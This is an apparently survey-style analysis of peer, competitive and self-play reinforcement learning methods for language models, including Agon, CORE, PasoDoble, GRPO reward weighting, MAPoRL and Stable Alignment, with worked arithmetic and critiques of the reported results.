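The main experiment trained Qwen3-0.6B on 3,000 problems from the hard part of DeepMath, a math dataset, and tested it on 300 others. Every training method generated 16 responses per training problem. Some methods answered in one pass, while others wrote a first attempt and then a final response.

| Method | Passes | Accuracy (%) | Tokens in final response |
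|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 1 | 23 | 6,100 |
| GRPO | 1 | 30 | 8,100 |
| Training on the model's own earlier attempts | 2 | 32 | 7,900 |
| Two untrained copies reading each other's attempts | 2 | 34 | 6,900 |
| GRPO, with the trained model revising its own answer | 2 | 35 | 8,000 |
| Cooperative: summaries but no bonus | 2 | 46 | 5,100 |
| Agon | 2 | 61 | 3,500 |

GRPO reached 30% accuracy in a single pass. Reading the other model's summaries raised accuracy by 16 points, and the bonus added another 15, putting Agon 31 points ahead. Agon's lead was 26 points over the GRPO model that revised its own answer.

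The developers also describe Agon's gain as about eight times that of the two untrained copies. They measure both gains from GRPO's 30%, even though the untrained copies started from 23%. Measured from 23%, the gains are 38 and 11 points, a ratio of about 3.5.

The trained drafter scored 46% by itself in one pass, which is a fairer comparison with GRPO's 30%. It had practised on only a quarter as many plain problems, because each model drafts in half of the steps and writes half as many responses when it does. The developers suggest that checking a rival's work also teaches a model to solve problems alone. They didn't test the cooperative run's drafter this way, so the 16-point gain may have little to do with competition.

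Agon's final responses are less than half as long as GRPO's, although its reward doesn't favor short responses. A solver that has read a correct summary needs to explore less, and its responses averaged 2,300 tokens. The developers didn't report the length of the drafts, so Agon may not use fewer tokens overall. In a side experiment, they gave the solver extra reward when both answers were right and the solver's response was shorter. This cut the final response to 2,600 tokens and left accuracy at 60%.

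#### Larger models and code

On the same mathematics test, Agon helped four other models too, but its lead was smaller for models that started out stronger.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Agon | Agon's lead over GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 23 | 30 | 61 | 31 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38 | 46 | 70 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 44 | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 50 | 58 | 73 | 15 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52 | 59 | 71 | 12 |

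The 0.6B model trained with Agon did slightly better than the 4B model trained with GRPO (61% against 59%), though it used two passes. The four larger models all ended between 70% and 73%, so a model that starts much stronger may gain little.

For code, the developers trained Qwen3-1.7B on easy competition problems, with unit tests as the verifier. The model solved 18% of the test problems before training, 24% after GRPO, 29% after cooperative training and 34% with Agon. The methods ranked in the same order as in mathematics, but with 300 test problems, the 5-point difference between cooperation and competition could be due to chance.

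#### Single runs and an alternative explanation

Each figure comes from one training run. The 95% confidence intervals for the main test are about ±5.5 points, but they cover only the choice of test problems, not the variation between training runs. At test time, the developers tried each model as the drafter and reported the better order. If the two orders were equally good, picking the better result would add at most about 1.6 points on average, and the cooperative run had the same advantage.

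The reason the bonus works is less clear. A solver's chance of success depends partly on which draft it happens to read. A poor attempt can reach the right answer because the draft was good, and normalisation then rewards the attempt for its luck. The bonus partly corrects this by giving a larger reward for success after a bad draft. It may therefore work simply by giving hard cases more weight, in which case competition itself contributes nothing. The developers acknowledge that their experiments can't separate the two explanations. Their comparisons also didn't include a model trained against a frozen drafter, so the results don't show that the rival has to be learning.

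### Competition compared with cooperation

In *CORE* (Mishra, Aubakirov and colleagues, 2026), two models earn a bonus for learning from each other's successes. Each model first tries a problem twice. If any attempt succeeds, the program usually shows both models the approach that worked, without the answer, and they try again. A model that failed at first earns the bonus if it now succeeds.

Mishra and colleagues also give a simple formula for what a pair can achieve. If the two models are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and both are right with probability p₁₂, then

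probability that at least one is right = p₁ + p₂ − p₁₂

If one model solves 60% of problems, the other solves 70%, and both solve the same 50%, then 80% of problems are solved by at least one model. The 10-point gain over the better model comes from the problems that only the weaker model solves.

Agon's bonus rewards this kind of success. CORE's bonus rewards a model for learning to solve a problem its peer has already solved. This raises p₁ and p₁₂ equally, so the pair's total on that problem doesn't change. To make the models' successes overlap less, CORE separately rewards solutions that differ from the others.

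After a 3B and a 4B model trained together on 1,000 problems, at least one of them was right on 92.1% of MATH problems, compared with 74.8% for single-model training. A user would still have to know which of the two answers to trust. This mattered little in a test with three models on AIME problems, where a majority vote was right 81.2% of the time and at least one model was right 82.6% of the time.

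Lin and colleagues have models cooperate on harder questions and compete on easier ones. The models rank the training questions by difficulty, and the researchers use a formula from educational testing to estimate each model's chance of answering correctly alone. If the average chance is below 50%, they prompt the models to combine the strengths of their solutions. Otherwise, they prompt them to look for flaws in each other's solutions. They report that switching worked better than always cooperating or always competing. But this doesn't test competitive rewards, because only the instructions change and the reward formula stays the same.

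### Elo-Evolve's opponents don't learn

Only one model learns in *Elo-Evolve*, although Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026) describe the method as co-evolution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against three stronger opponents, whose responses to all the training prompts they generated beforehand. During training, a program looks up one of these responses, and a frozen judge compares it with each of the learning model's responses to the same prompt. The reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. To discourage padding, a response more than 300 words longer than the opponent's also gets 0.

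In Elo-Evolve, all the policy's responses to a prompt face the same opponent, whose response sets the standard to beat. A different opponent therefore changes which responses win, and if all of them win or all of them lose, the policy learns nothing from them. In Agon, the opponent cancels out because an answer key determines whether a response is right, whatever the rival does.

Zhao and colleagues therefore choose opponents of similar strength, using Elo ratings as in chess. An opponent's chance of selection is proportional to exp(−d/T), where d is the difference between its rating and the policy's, and T controls how strongly selection favors close matches. Ratings start at 1350 for the policy, 1400 for Qwen2.5-14B, 1700 for Qwen2.5-32B and 2000 for Qwen3-8B. With T at 200, the policy at first faces the 14B model 79% of the time and Qwen3-8B only 4%. As the policy wins, its rating rises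 and it meets the stronger opponents more often.

The table gives results after 500 steps. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's responses to those of a reference model, and its second score corrects for length. MT-Bench grades conversations out of 10.

| Training | AlpacaEval (%) | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4 | 33.6 | 7.84 |
| Scores from a reward model | 49.0 | 37.4 | 7.79 |
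| Always against the 14B model | 48.2 | 35.8 | 7.99 |
| Always against the 32B model | 51.2 | 35.6 | 7.89 |
| Always against Qwen3-8B | 46.5 | 34.3 | 7.86 |
| Elo-Evolve | 51.2 | 38.0 | 7.82 |

Elo-Evolve tied with the best fixed opponent on the first measure and beat the reward model by only 0.6 points on the second. Its MT-Bench score had dropped from 8.04 at step 300, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to Qwen3-8B getting worse, from 8.15 to 7.86. But Qwen3-8B's responses were stored before training and couldn't have changed. The 8.15 and 7.86 are actually the scores of the policy trained only against Qwen3-8B. Zhao and colleagues give the same explanation for a sharp fall in another run, where it can't be right either.

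In *Teach-to-Reason* (2026), a teacher improves by competing with its own earlier version, and a second model learns by comparing its reasoning with the teacher's. The teacher falls between a frozen opponent and a responsive one, because it gets stronger but the second model has no effect on how it improves.

### Rivals that set the problems

A rival can also write the problems. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of a model, a challenger and a solver. The challenger earns rewards for writing problems near the edge of the solver's ability, and the solver learns to solve them. The two take turns, each staying frozen while the other learns (*Beyond Uncertainty*, 2026). *Beyond Uncertainty* trains the challenger against several solvers and adds a reward for questions on which the solvers disagree.

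Methods of this kind differ in how they measure difficulty. *J-Zero* (2026) subtracts the solver's average judge score from 1. PasoDoble, the method in *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), uses 1.1 − p, where p is the share of the solver's answers that match the challenger's own answer. If p is 0.2 or less, the challenger gets nothing. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) uses 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is now the share of responses that give the solver's most common answer. It uses this score to select questions and doesn't train a challenger.

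| Solver's score, or p | J-Zero | PasoDoble | Direct Self-Evolving Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Besides rewarding difficulty, J-Zero and PasoDoble discourage repetition, since a challenger could otherwise keep asking the same hard question. J-Zero also discourages malformed tasks.

PasoDoble has a cut-off because a challenger can make any problem impossible by supplying a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 mini check samples of the challenger's answers, and it found them correct for 31% of the problems below the cut-off, 73% of those the solver sometimes matched, and 90% of those it always matched. The solver trains only on the middle group, so about a quarter of the answers it is graded against are wrong.

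#### Whether the challenger has to learn

PasoDoble provides the direct test that Agon lacks. Zhang and colleagues trained six Qwen models of 0.5B to 4B parameters with a learning challenger, and again with a frozen one. Freezing the challenger lowered the solver's average over six mathematics benchmarks in every case, by 1.1 to 4.4 points. For Qwen3-1.7B, the average was 38.3% with a learning challenger, 36.1% with a frozen one, and 35.1% when one model played both roles. The differences are small, but they all favour separate models that both learn.

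Training the two models in turns worked about as well as training them at the same time, with a higher average on two of the six models.

Some of PasoDoble's gain doesn't come from the challenger's answers. Before the competition, both models learned the required format from examples, after which Qwen3-1.7B scored 24.6%. When Zhang and colleagues then gave random rewards to every correctly formatted response, the solver still reached 32.2%, more than half of the way to 38.3%. Wilson and colleagues noted that Qwen models often improve with uninformative rewards. The challenger also relied on a large collection of outside mathematical text. It read passages from the collection before writing its problems, and it copied 40–49% of the problems directly from those passages.

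A challenger's reward is a poor measure of its progress, because the same question gets a lower reward once the solver has learned to answer it. In *Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels* (2026), the challenger's reward rose, fell as the solver improved, and then settled at a positive level. A developer watching only that reward might think the challenger was getting worse.

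### A generator rewarded for what the learner can learn

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026, from Tel Aviv University, Stanford and elsewhere) applied the idea to pretraining, starting with two untrained models and no data. One model, the generator, writes short programs in a minimal programming language, and running them produces sequences of bytes. For example, one program outputs 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on. The other model, the learner, is trained to predict each byte from the ones before it.

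Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the generator for sequences that were hard to predict. But random bytes are the hardest of all, and the learner gains nothing from them. PasoDoble's cut-off wouldn't work here either, because there is no answer to match. They instead reward sequences that fit what the learner has recently been able to learn:

reward = |g · d|

Here g is the gradient of the learner's loss on the sequence, and d is the difference between the learner's current weights and its weights halfway back through training. The calculation also scales each weight by the size of the optimiser's steps.

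Suppose the learner has only two weights, which have recently moved by +2 and +1. A sequence that would push them by +1 and +0.5 earns 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5. One that would push them by +1 and −2 earns 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, even though the push is stronger. A sequence the learner already predicts perfectly produces no push and also earns 0. Random bytes push the weights in directions unrelated to the learner's progress, so they should earn little. Unlike J-Zero's challenger, the generator is not rewarded simply because the learner does badly.

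The table compares rewards for learners with 1 million parameters. It gives the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of real data that neither model had trained on. Lower is better, and guessing uniformly among the 256 possible bytes would take 8 bits.

| Generator's reward | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with recent learning | 5.34 | 5.96 | 2.27 |
| The same rewards, shuffled among the programs | 5.96 | 7.14 | 2.91 |
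| Fall in the learner's loss after an update | 7.40 | 7.59 | 3.67 |
| No generator, only random programs | 7.75 | 7.83 | 3.93 |
| The first reward with its sign reversed | 10.62 | 10.59 | 7.67 |

The seemingly more direct reward, the actual fall in loss, did much worse, partly because some of those runs became unstable. Shuffling the rewards so that they no longer matched the programs still kept about three-quarters of the improvement over random programs on text, but only about a third on images, so the choice of reward mattered more on images. Other parts of the method, such as reusing and slightly altering earlier programs, may account for much of what remained on text.

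The generator also found patterns that random search missed. Sequences like the Fibonacci numbers appeared within 512 rounds, while 164 million random programs produced none. The learner's predictions of real data kept improving with more computation, but its 5.34 bits per byte on text is still poor, and the largest models had fewer than 25 million parameters. Cowsik and colleagues also made limited use of real data during development, choosing the training settings with text and DNA.

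Self-play can speed up later learning from real data. A 24-million-parameter model needed 320 million tokens of audio to converge after self-play, compared with 496 million when it started from random weights. By the end of training, its lead in prediction over the randomly initialized model had narrowed considerably, and the comparison does not include the computation used for self-play.

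## How peer feedback is weighed against the task

A developer who has both a verifier and a cohort of peers must decide how much each should count. The simplest rule is a weighted average:

reward = (1 − λ) × task reward + λ × peer reward

At λ = 0 the peers have no effect, and at λ = 1 only the peers matter. If some peers deserve more trust than others, each can have its own weight, and the task keeps whatever is left:

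reward = (1 − λ₁ − λ₂) × task reward + λ₁ × first peer's reward + λ₂ × second peer's reward

The same formulas work for losses. Some methods keep the task signal at full strength and add the peer signal multiplied by a weight w. This is equivalent to setting λ = w / (1 + w), except for the overall size of the update. Deep mutual learning weights its two terms equally (w = 1), which corresponds to λ = 0.5.

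### When a peer prefers the wrong responses

Suppose a model writes four programs for the same task and only the first passes the tests. The task rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, but a peer acting as judge gives the programs scores of 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. If the total reward gives weight λ to the peer's score and 1 − λ to the task reward, the correct program gets 1 − 0.8λ and the best of the wrong ones get 0.9λ. The correct program therefore ranks first only when λ is below 1/1.7, or about 0.59.

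| λ | Combined rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0.25 | 0.80, 0.225, 0.225, 0.20 | +1.73, −0.54, −0.54, −0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.60, 0.45, 0.45, 0.40 | +1.67, −0.33, −0.33, −1.00 |
| 0.58 | 0.536, 0.522, 0.522, 0.464 | +0.90, +0.40, +0.40, −1.69 |
| 0.75 | 0.40, 0.675, 0.675, 0.60 | −1.67, +0.78, +0.78, +0.11 |

Up to λ = 0.5, the peer's scores hardly affect the correct program's advantage. The combined rewards move closer together, but GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which shrinks from 0.433 to 0.075, and this restores most of the gap. Above λ = 0.56, the second and third programs get positive advantages even while the correct one still ranks first. A developer who raises λ in small steps may therefore see almost no effect at first and then a large one.

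### When every response fails the task

Now suppose all four programs fail and the peer's scores stay the same. The combined rewards are λ times the peer's scores p, and their standard deviation is λ times that of the peer's scores, so λ cancels:

advantage = (λp − λ × mean(p)) / (λ × std(p)) = (p − mean(p)) / std(p)

The advantages are −1.71, +0.69, +0.69 and +0.34 whether λ is 0.9 or 0.001. (The tiny constant in GRPO's denominator matters only when λ is extremely small.) The same thing happens when all four programs pass.

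Such groups are common. In one batch of 256 mathematics problems from Liu, Ram and colleagues, a 1.5B model failed all five of its attempts on 70 problems, or 27%. If a peer had scored those attempts under the combined objective, its scores would have determined the whole update on those problems, which were the hardest in the batch.

Gwak and Ritter (2026) encountered this effect in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* when they added a bonus to TTRL's majority-vote reward. Their bonus depends on the model's own token probabilities rather than on a peer, but the arithmetic is the same. A response earns 1 if it matches the vote and −1 if it doesn't, and the bonus, with λ = 0.1, changes this by at most 0.05. But when all the responses match the vote, the bonus determines the whole update.

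Gwak and Ritter also tried random bonuses to check whether any variation would help in these groups. After training on 30 problems, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 25.5% on four benchmarks with no bonus, 26.0% with random bonuses and 27.6% with the best real bonus. Their confidence intervals for the gains include zero. Random bonuses did no visible harm in this short run, but a biased peer could do more damage, as it can with votes.

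### Keeping the peer weight in force

There are several ways to stop λ from cancelling. The table applies each of them to the four programs at λ = 0.1.

| Method | One program passes | All four fail |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the combined reward | +1.73, −0.57, −0.57, −0.60 | −1.71, +0.69, +0.69, +0.34 |
| Normalise each signal separately, then weight them | +1.39, −0.45, −0.45, −0.49 | −0.17, +0.07, +0.07, +0.03 |
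| Don't divide by the standard deviation | +0.625, −0.205, −0.205, −0.215 | −0.05, +0.02, +0.02, +0.01 |
| Skip groups with equal task rewards | +1.73, −0.57, −0.57, −0.60 | No update |
| Count the peer's score only if the program passes | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | No update |

Most experiments on these methods combine a task reward with rewards for things like format and length. They show how combining rewards affects training, but not how well the methods work when some of the reward comes from peers that are also learning.

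#### Separate normalisation

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) normalise each reward within its group, add the weighted results, and then rescale the totals across the whole batch. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for following the required format. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Method | Tool-calling accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
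|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| GRPO without dividing | 29.3 | 0 |
| Separate normalisation | 32.8 | 80.7 |

Without division, the model never learned the format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so differences in correctness may have outweighed the format reward. A peer that uses only a narrow part of its scoring scale could lose influence in the same way.

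Separate normalisation also changes the effect of a given λ. In the first example, the correct program now loses its lead at λ = 0.49 instead of 0.59. The peer's scores have a smaller standard deviation than the task rewards (0.29 against 0.43), so normalising scales them up more.

*CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) points out that this stretching has no limit, so a trivial difference in a secondary reward can be penalised more than a wrong answer. Suppose eight responses are all correct, and one scores 0.01 lower than the others on a secondary reward with the same weight as correctness. That response's normalised scores add up to −2.47. A wrong response gets only −1.87 in a group where half the responses are right and the secondary rewards follow correctness exactly.

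Their remedy adjusts the secondary scores as little as possible to meet two conditions. A response with a higher task reward can't have a lower secondary score, and all responses with the maximum task reward must have the same secondary score. For the four programs, the first condition cancels the peer's scores completely, because the peer put the correct program last. On three models, this method did better on average than seven alternatives across mathematics, code, instruction following and writing. It also did better than dropping the secondary rewards. Dropping them had raised one model's mathematics score by 7.9 points but lowered its writing score by 5.3.

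#### Leaving out the division

Peer scores are usually graded and noisy, so division can enlarge noise as well as real differences. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of responses when the rewards came from a learned reward model, but made little difference when the rewards were exact. In *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains models to forecast events, removing the division made the predicted probabilities more accurate without significantly changing how often the top prediction was right.

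Averaging several votes can also make training unstable. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a recommendation task in which a single vote out of 40 can get the same advantage as a unanimous vote, because a group with only one vote has a tiny standard deviation. One training run on such averages diverged after about 850 steps, but another that controlled response length trained normally.

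With only two responses in a group, division leaves only the sign of the difference between their rewards (*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, 2026). λ then has no effect unless it is large enough to change which response ranks first.

#### Skipping groups and gating

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) notes that a group in which every response fails contains no contrast between right and wrong. A developer can therefore leave such groups out, but the filter has to use the task rewards alone, because including the peers' scores would make the groups seem informative. However, leaving them out also removes the peers' feedback from the hardest problems, where there is nothing else to learn from.

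With gating, the peer's score counts only when the response passes the task, so the correct program ranks first for every value of λ. Agon also gates its bonus, which a solver earns only for a right answer. Gating doesn't help when every response passes, but CONCUR's second condition covers that case.

Liu, Dong and colleagues compared gating a reward with lowering its weight. They trained a 7B model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with one reward for correctness and one for length. The model learned to write short responses much more easily than correct ones. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect, and responses became clearly longer only at 0.25. When they instead gated the length reward, giving it only to correct responses, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of responses over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. If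 the peer's reward is easier to earn than the task's, a modest cut in λ may be just as ineffective.

### Peer-Predictive Self-Training

All the methods above use one peer weight for every response. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, calculate a separate weight for each response and use no task signal at all. Their score comes from peer prediction, a theory of how to reward honest reports that nobody can check. Training on one problem goes as follows:

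1. The models answer one after another, each reading the earlier responses. Their order changes at random between passes through the data.
2. The last response serves as the group's answer, because its writer has read all the others.
3. Each of the other models calculates how much its own response helps it predict the last one.
4. Each of these models trains on its own response, with a weight that depends on the score from step 3. The last model trains on the last response at full weight.

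The score and the weight are

r = log p(last response | problem, own response) − log p(last response | problem)

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(r / 3))

where 3 is a temperature that controls how quickly the weight changes.

| Score r | How the last response's probability changes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 20 times less likely | 0.73 |
| 0 | No change | 0.50 |
| 3 | 20 times more likely | 0.27 |

The score is the sum over all the tokens in the last response, so in practice it can be far outside this range. If a model's own response makes each of 200 tokens 10% more likely, r is 19 and the weight is 0.002.

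#### Does a larger weight correct a poor response?

Feng and colleagues argue that a response that doesn't help predict the group's answer needs more correction and should therefore get a larger update. But the update trains the model to produce that same response more often. The group's answer affects only the update's weight, which is never negative, so this step doesn't move the model towards the group's answer.

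Suppose a model gives two responses equally often, an informative one with r = 3 and a less informative one with r = −3. When it writes the informative response, training raises that response's raw score by 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.13. When it writes the other, training lowers the informative response's raw score by 0.73 × 0.5 = 0.37. The informative response's raw score falls on average, so the formula acts like a reward that is higher for less informative responses. If the two weights (0.27 and 0.73) were equal, the changes would cancel, for the same reason that Agon's margin has no expected effect.

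The method could still work for other reasons. The last model to respond trains on a response that draws on all the others, and with three models, each is last about a third of the time. The score is also close to zero when a model could already predict the last response from the problem alone. Such problems are probably easy for the model, so they may get larger weights than problems where its response made a big difference. That would favour problems the model usually answers correctly.

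Feng and colleagues' theoretical analysis doesn't settle the question because its equations assume what is in doubt, namely that a model's ability never falls, and rises whenever it is below the group's.

#### Results

Feng and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B together on the problems in each benchmark, without the answers, for five passes, then tested them on the same problems. The table gives averages over the three models. The third column shows results when each model trained on its own outputs, and the fourth shows results when the models trained on responses that matched a majority vote.

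| Benchmark | Before training (%) | Own outputs | Majority vote | Peer-Predictive Self-Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous equations (SimulEq) | 15.6 | 15.3 | 15.6 | 18.6 |
| MATH-500, integer answers | 26.0 | 26.6 | 26.2 | 28.1 |
| Arithmetic word problems (MultiArith) | 64.5 | 64.7 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

The average gains were 3.0, 2.2 and 4.3 points, and the method beat both alternatives for every model on every benchmark, but some of the leads were tiny. Gemma scored 57.5% on MultiArith, compared with 57.3% after training on its own outputs, and its score varied by about 3 points between random seeds.

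Neither alternative isolates the effect of the weights, because the models don't read one another's responses in either. A run with the same shared responses but equal weights would test whether the weights help, and reversing the sign of r would test whether its current sign is correct.

The method also assumes that the group's answer is better than an individual model's. On the MATH-500 problems, a vote of the three untrained models was right 25.8% of the time, while Qwen alone was right 32.6%. The method uses the last response rather than a vote, but when a weaker model writes that response, Qwen's weight depends on how well it predicts a response worse than its own.

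### Mutual Reinforcement Learning

Another approach uses a verifier to judge responses and peers only to supply extra experience. In Mutual Reinforcement Learning, each model runs GRPO on its own responses, with rewards from an answer key. Liu, Ram and colleagues compared three kinds of sharing, which differ in what they add to this training. If a learner fails all five of its attempts at a problem and a peer succeeds in two of its five, the learner would learn nothing from GRPO alone.

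| Rule | What the peer shares | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|
| Peer Rollout Pooling | All five responses | Trains on all ten, with advantages of +2 for the two correct ones and −0.5 for the rest |
| Cross-Policy GRPO Advantage Sharing | The rewards | Compares its own attempts with the pooled average, which makes all five slightly less likely |
| Success-Gated Transfer | One correct response | Trains on it directly, with a weight of 0.1 |

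When models pool their responses, each learner trains on peer responses that it would rarely have written itself. Reinforcement learning normally corrects for this by weighting each response by the learner's probability of writing it, divided by the probability from the model that did write it. When Liu, Ram and colleagues skipped this correction and treated the peer's responses as the learner's own, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended at 58% on the MATH test, compared with 69% with the correction. Qwen3-1.7B-Base peaked near 54% without the correction and then fell to 46%.

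Sharing rewards is safer because each model still trains only on its own responses. The peer's results can show that a problem is solvable, but they don't show how to solve it.

Success-Gated Transfer does show how, and it avoids the cancelling of λ. The weight of 0.1 multiplies a separate loss that GRPO's normalisation never touches:

total loss = GRPO loss + 0.1 × (−log probability of the peer's correct response)

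The second term applies only when all the learner's attempts have failed and a peer has succeeded. Because the verifier has checked the peer's answer, this term can't spread wrong final answers, but it can still spread faulty reasoning that led to a right one.

#### Which rule worked best

Liu, Ram and colleagues trained the two Qwen models together on MATH. The table gives the gain over the untrained model in percentage points. In the last row, each model first trained alone with GRPO and then learned from all of the other model's correct responses.

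| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | +16.9 | +21.5 |
| Success-Gated Transfer | +17.9 | +25.3 |
| GRPO, then fine-tuning on the peer's correct responses | +8.8 | +14.6 |

Success-Gated Transfer did best of the three sharing rules. Sharing rewards matched or slightly beat GRPO for most of the run, and pooling lowered the two models' average accuracy. Each configuration ran only once, so the one-point gain for the first model could be due to chance. The last row suggests that timing and selection matter a great deal, since the same kind of peer solution was harmful when the learner trained on it afterwards and on every problem.

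The rule applied to only about 3% of the problems in a sample batch and added less than 1% to the number of response tokens the models had to process, whereas pooling doubled the number of tokens. Two models with similar weaknesses can learn little from each other, and on 61 of the 256 problems neither model produced a correct response.

The gains were larger for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Ministral-3B-Instruct, at 10 to 30 points over GRPO on several question-answering tests. Much of the improvement may have come from learning the answer format. Several of the models started with low scores, a correct answer in the wrong format counted as a failure, and a peer's correct response also showed the right format.

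### MAPoRL

A model can also earn rewards for the effect it has on its peers. In Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and try again over two or three turns. A reward model, which Park and colleagues call a verifier, estimates the probability that each answer is correct. The reward for an answer combines its own score with the average score of everyone's later answers:

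reward = (own score + γ × average score next turn + γ² × average score the turn after + …) / (1 + γ + γ² + …)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, works similarly to λ. At γ = 0, a model earns rewards only for its own answer. At γ = 1 with one turn left, the average score of the group's next answers makes up half the reward. Suppose a model offers a rough idea that scores 0.3, and the group's next answers average 0.9. Its reward is (0.3 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.6. A safer answer that scores 0.5 and leaves the group's average at 0.5 earns only 0.5.

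Park and colleagues use a simple game to argue that the models should learn together. Let S be the reward if cooperation succeeds, I the reward for a conventional answer and C the lower reward for contributing an unfinished idea. In a two-turn game, cooperating is worthwhile if the partner cooperates with a probability of at least

(I − C) / (S − I)

With S = 1, I = 0.6 and C = 0.4, that probability is 0.5. Cooperation is never worthwhile with a frozen partner that cooperates less often than this, but a partner that is still learning might start cooperating more.

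#### Bonuses for influence

Park and colleagues also tried explicit bonuses. A model receives one kind for correcting its own answer, and another when its answer comes just before the majority switches from wrong to right. If either change goes from right to wrong, the model receives a penalty of the same size.

A bonus of 2 for following a correct majority raised the net rate of such corrections from 17.6% to 19.2% of cases. Bonuses for influencing others had less effect. The largest relative improvement that Park and colleagues report, 17.2%, is an increase from 1.51% to 1.77% of cases. They attribute it to a bonus for wrong answers that help the group, but by their definitions, these figures are for cases in which the model's answer was right.

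With a bonus of 2 for a helpful wrong answer and none for a helpful right one, a wrong answer can earn more than a right one, since the ordinary reward can't exceed 1. Equal bonuses would remove this incentive to answer wrongly. In the full three-turn experiments, Park and colleagues set all the bonuses to 0, 1 or 2 and found only a modest gain.

Training made the discussions more useful. Models trained only on questions about logical implication improved from 67.7% to 72.0% on GSM8K over three turns of discussion, while untrained models fell from 67.7% to 64.0%. Working alone, however, trained models scored 60.4% and 61.1% on GSM8K, about the same as the 60.9% before training. So MAPoRL seems to teach models to use one another's answers, and a developer who plans to deploy a single model would gain little from it.

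### Changing the weight during training

Under GRPO, peer feedback can gain influence as a model improves, even if λ stays constant. When all eight responses in a group pass or all fail, peer feedback alone determines the group's update. This happens in only 0.8% of groups if the model's success rate on a problem is 50%, but in 43% if the success rate is 90%. Near the end of one of Leng and colleagues' runs, every response had the maximum task reward in 16% of the mathematics groups.

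Most published schedules for the weight λ are for training models to match each other's predictions, where λ doesn't cancel. For example, codistillation delays the start of matching, and Llama 4 Maverick's training changed the balance of losses over time.

The weight given to a peer's feedback can also depend on the peer's validation scores, as in OPCoD's tutor rule, or on its self-consistency, as in RLCCF's votes. Leng and colleagues' adaptive version of CONCUR compares a secondary reward with the task reward throughout training. The secondary reward can rank responses that have the maximum task reward, but only while the two rewards have agreed on other passing responses more often than chance would explain.

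Applied to peers, this would let a judge choose between two programs that pass every test only if its scores had usually matched the test results for programs that pass only some. It wouldn't work for mathematics problems with a reward of 0 or 1, because all correct answers have the same task reward, which leaves nothing to compare the judge's scores with. For these problems, CONCUR never uses the secondary reward to rank correct answers.

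Published sweeps of λ are rare. Xie and colleagues tuned it for each dataset, but only for prediction matching. No comparable sweep seems to exist for reinforcement learning that combines a verifier with peer scores. Liu, Ram and colleagues used 0.1 for shared solutions and 0.2 for shared rewards, but the best values for other cohorts could be quite different.

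## Peer training aimed at honesty and values

Most of the experiments so far measured performance on problems with checkable answers. Researchers have also used groups of models to make a model more honest, easier to check or better behaved. In much of this work, the models that give the feedback don't learn, so the results are weaker evidence about peer training than they may seem.

### Stable Alignment's simulated society

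Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*, built societies of 100 agents on a 10-by-10 grid. All the agents in a society ran on the same OpenAI model, such as GPT-4. A typical exchange went as follows:

1. One agent drafts an answer to a sensitive question, such as how to steal from a cash register without getting caught.
2. Some of the other agents rate the draft and explain their ratings.
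3. The first agent revises its answer and stores it in memory, where it can look it up when a similar question comes along.
4. Observers, which run on ChatGPT and have no memory, rate the draft and the revision from 1 to 7 for how well they fit shared social values and how engaging they are.

The records of these exchanges provided 169,000 training examples for a separate model, Alpaca, a version of LLaMA 7B that already follows instructions. The training method, Stable Alignment, has three stages. In the imitation stage, the model learns to prefer high-rated answers to low-rated ones. In the self-critic stage, it learns to write the feedback that an answer received. In the realignment stage, it learns to write both the feedback and a better answer when given a question and a bad answer.

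The first and third stages use the loss

loss = L(best) + 0.2 × Σ max(L(best) − L(other) + margin, 0)

where L is the ordinary loss on an answer, the sum runs over three lower-rated answers to the same question, and the margin grows with the difference in ratings. Suppose the best answer has a loss of 1.2, a low-rated one has a loss of 1.7, and the margin is 1. The low-rated answer then adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Once its loss reaches 2.2, it adds nothing, so the model doesn't keep pushing down answers that it already finds unlikely.

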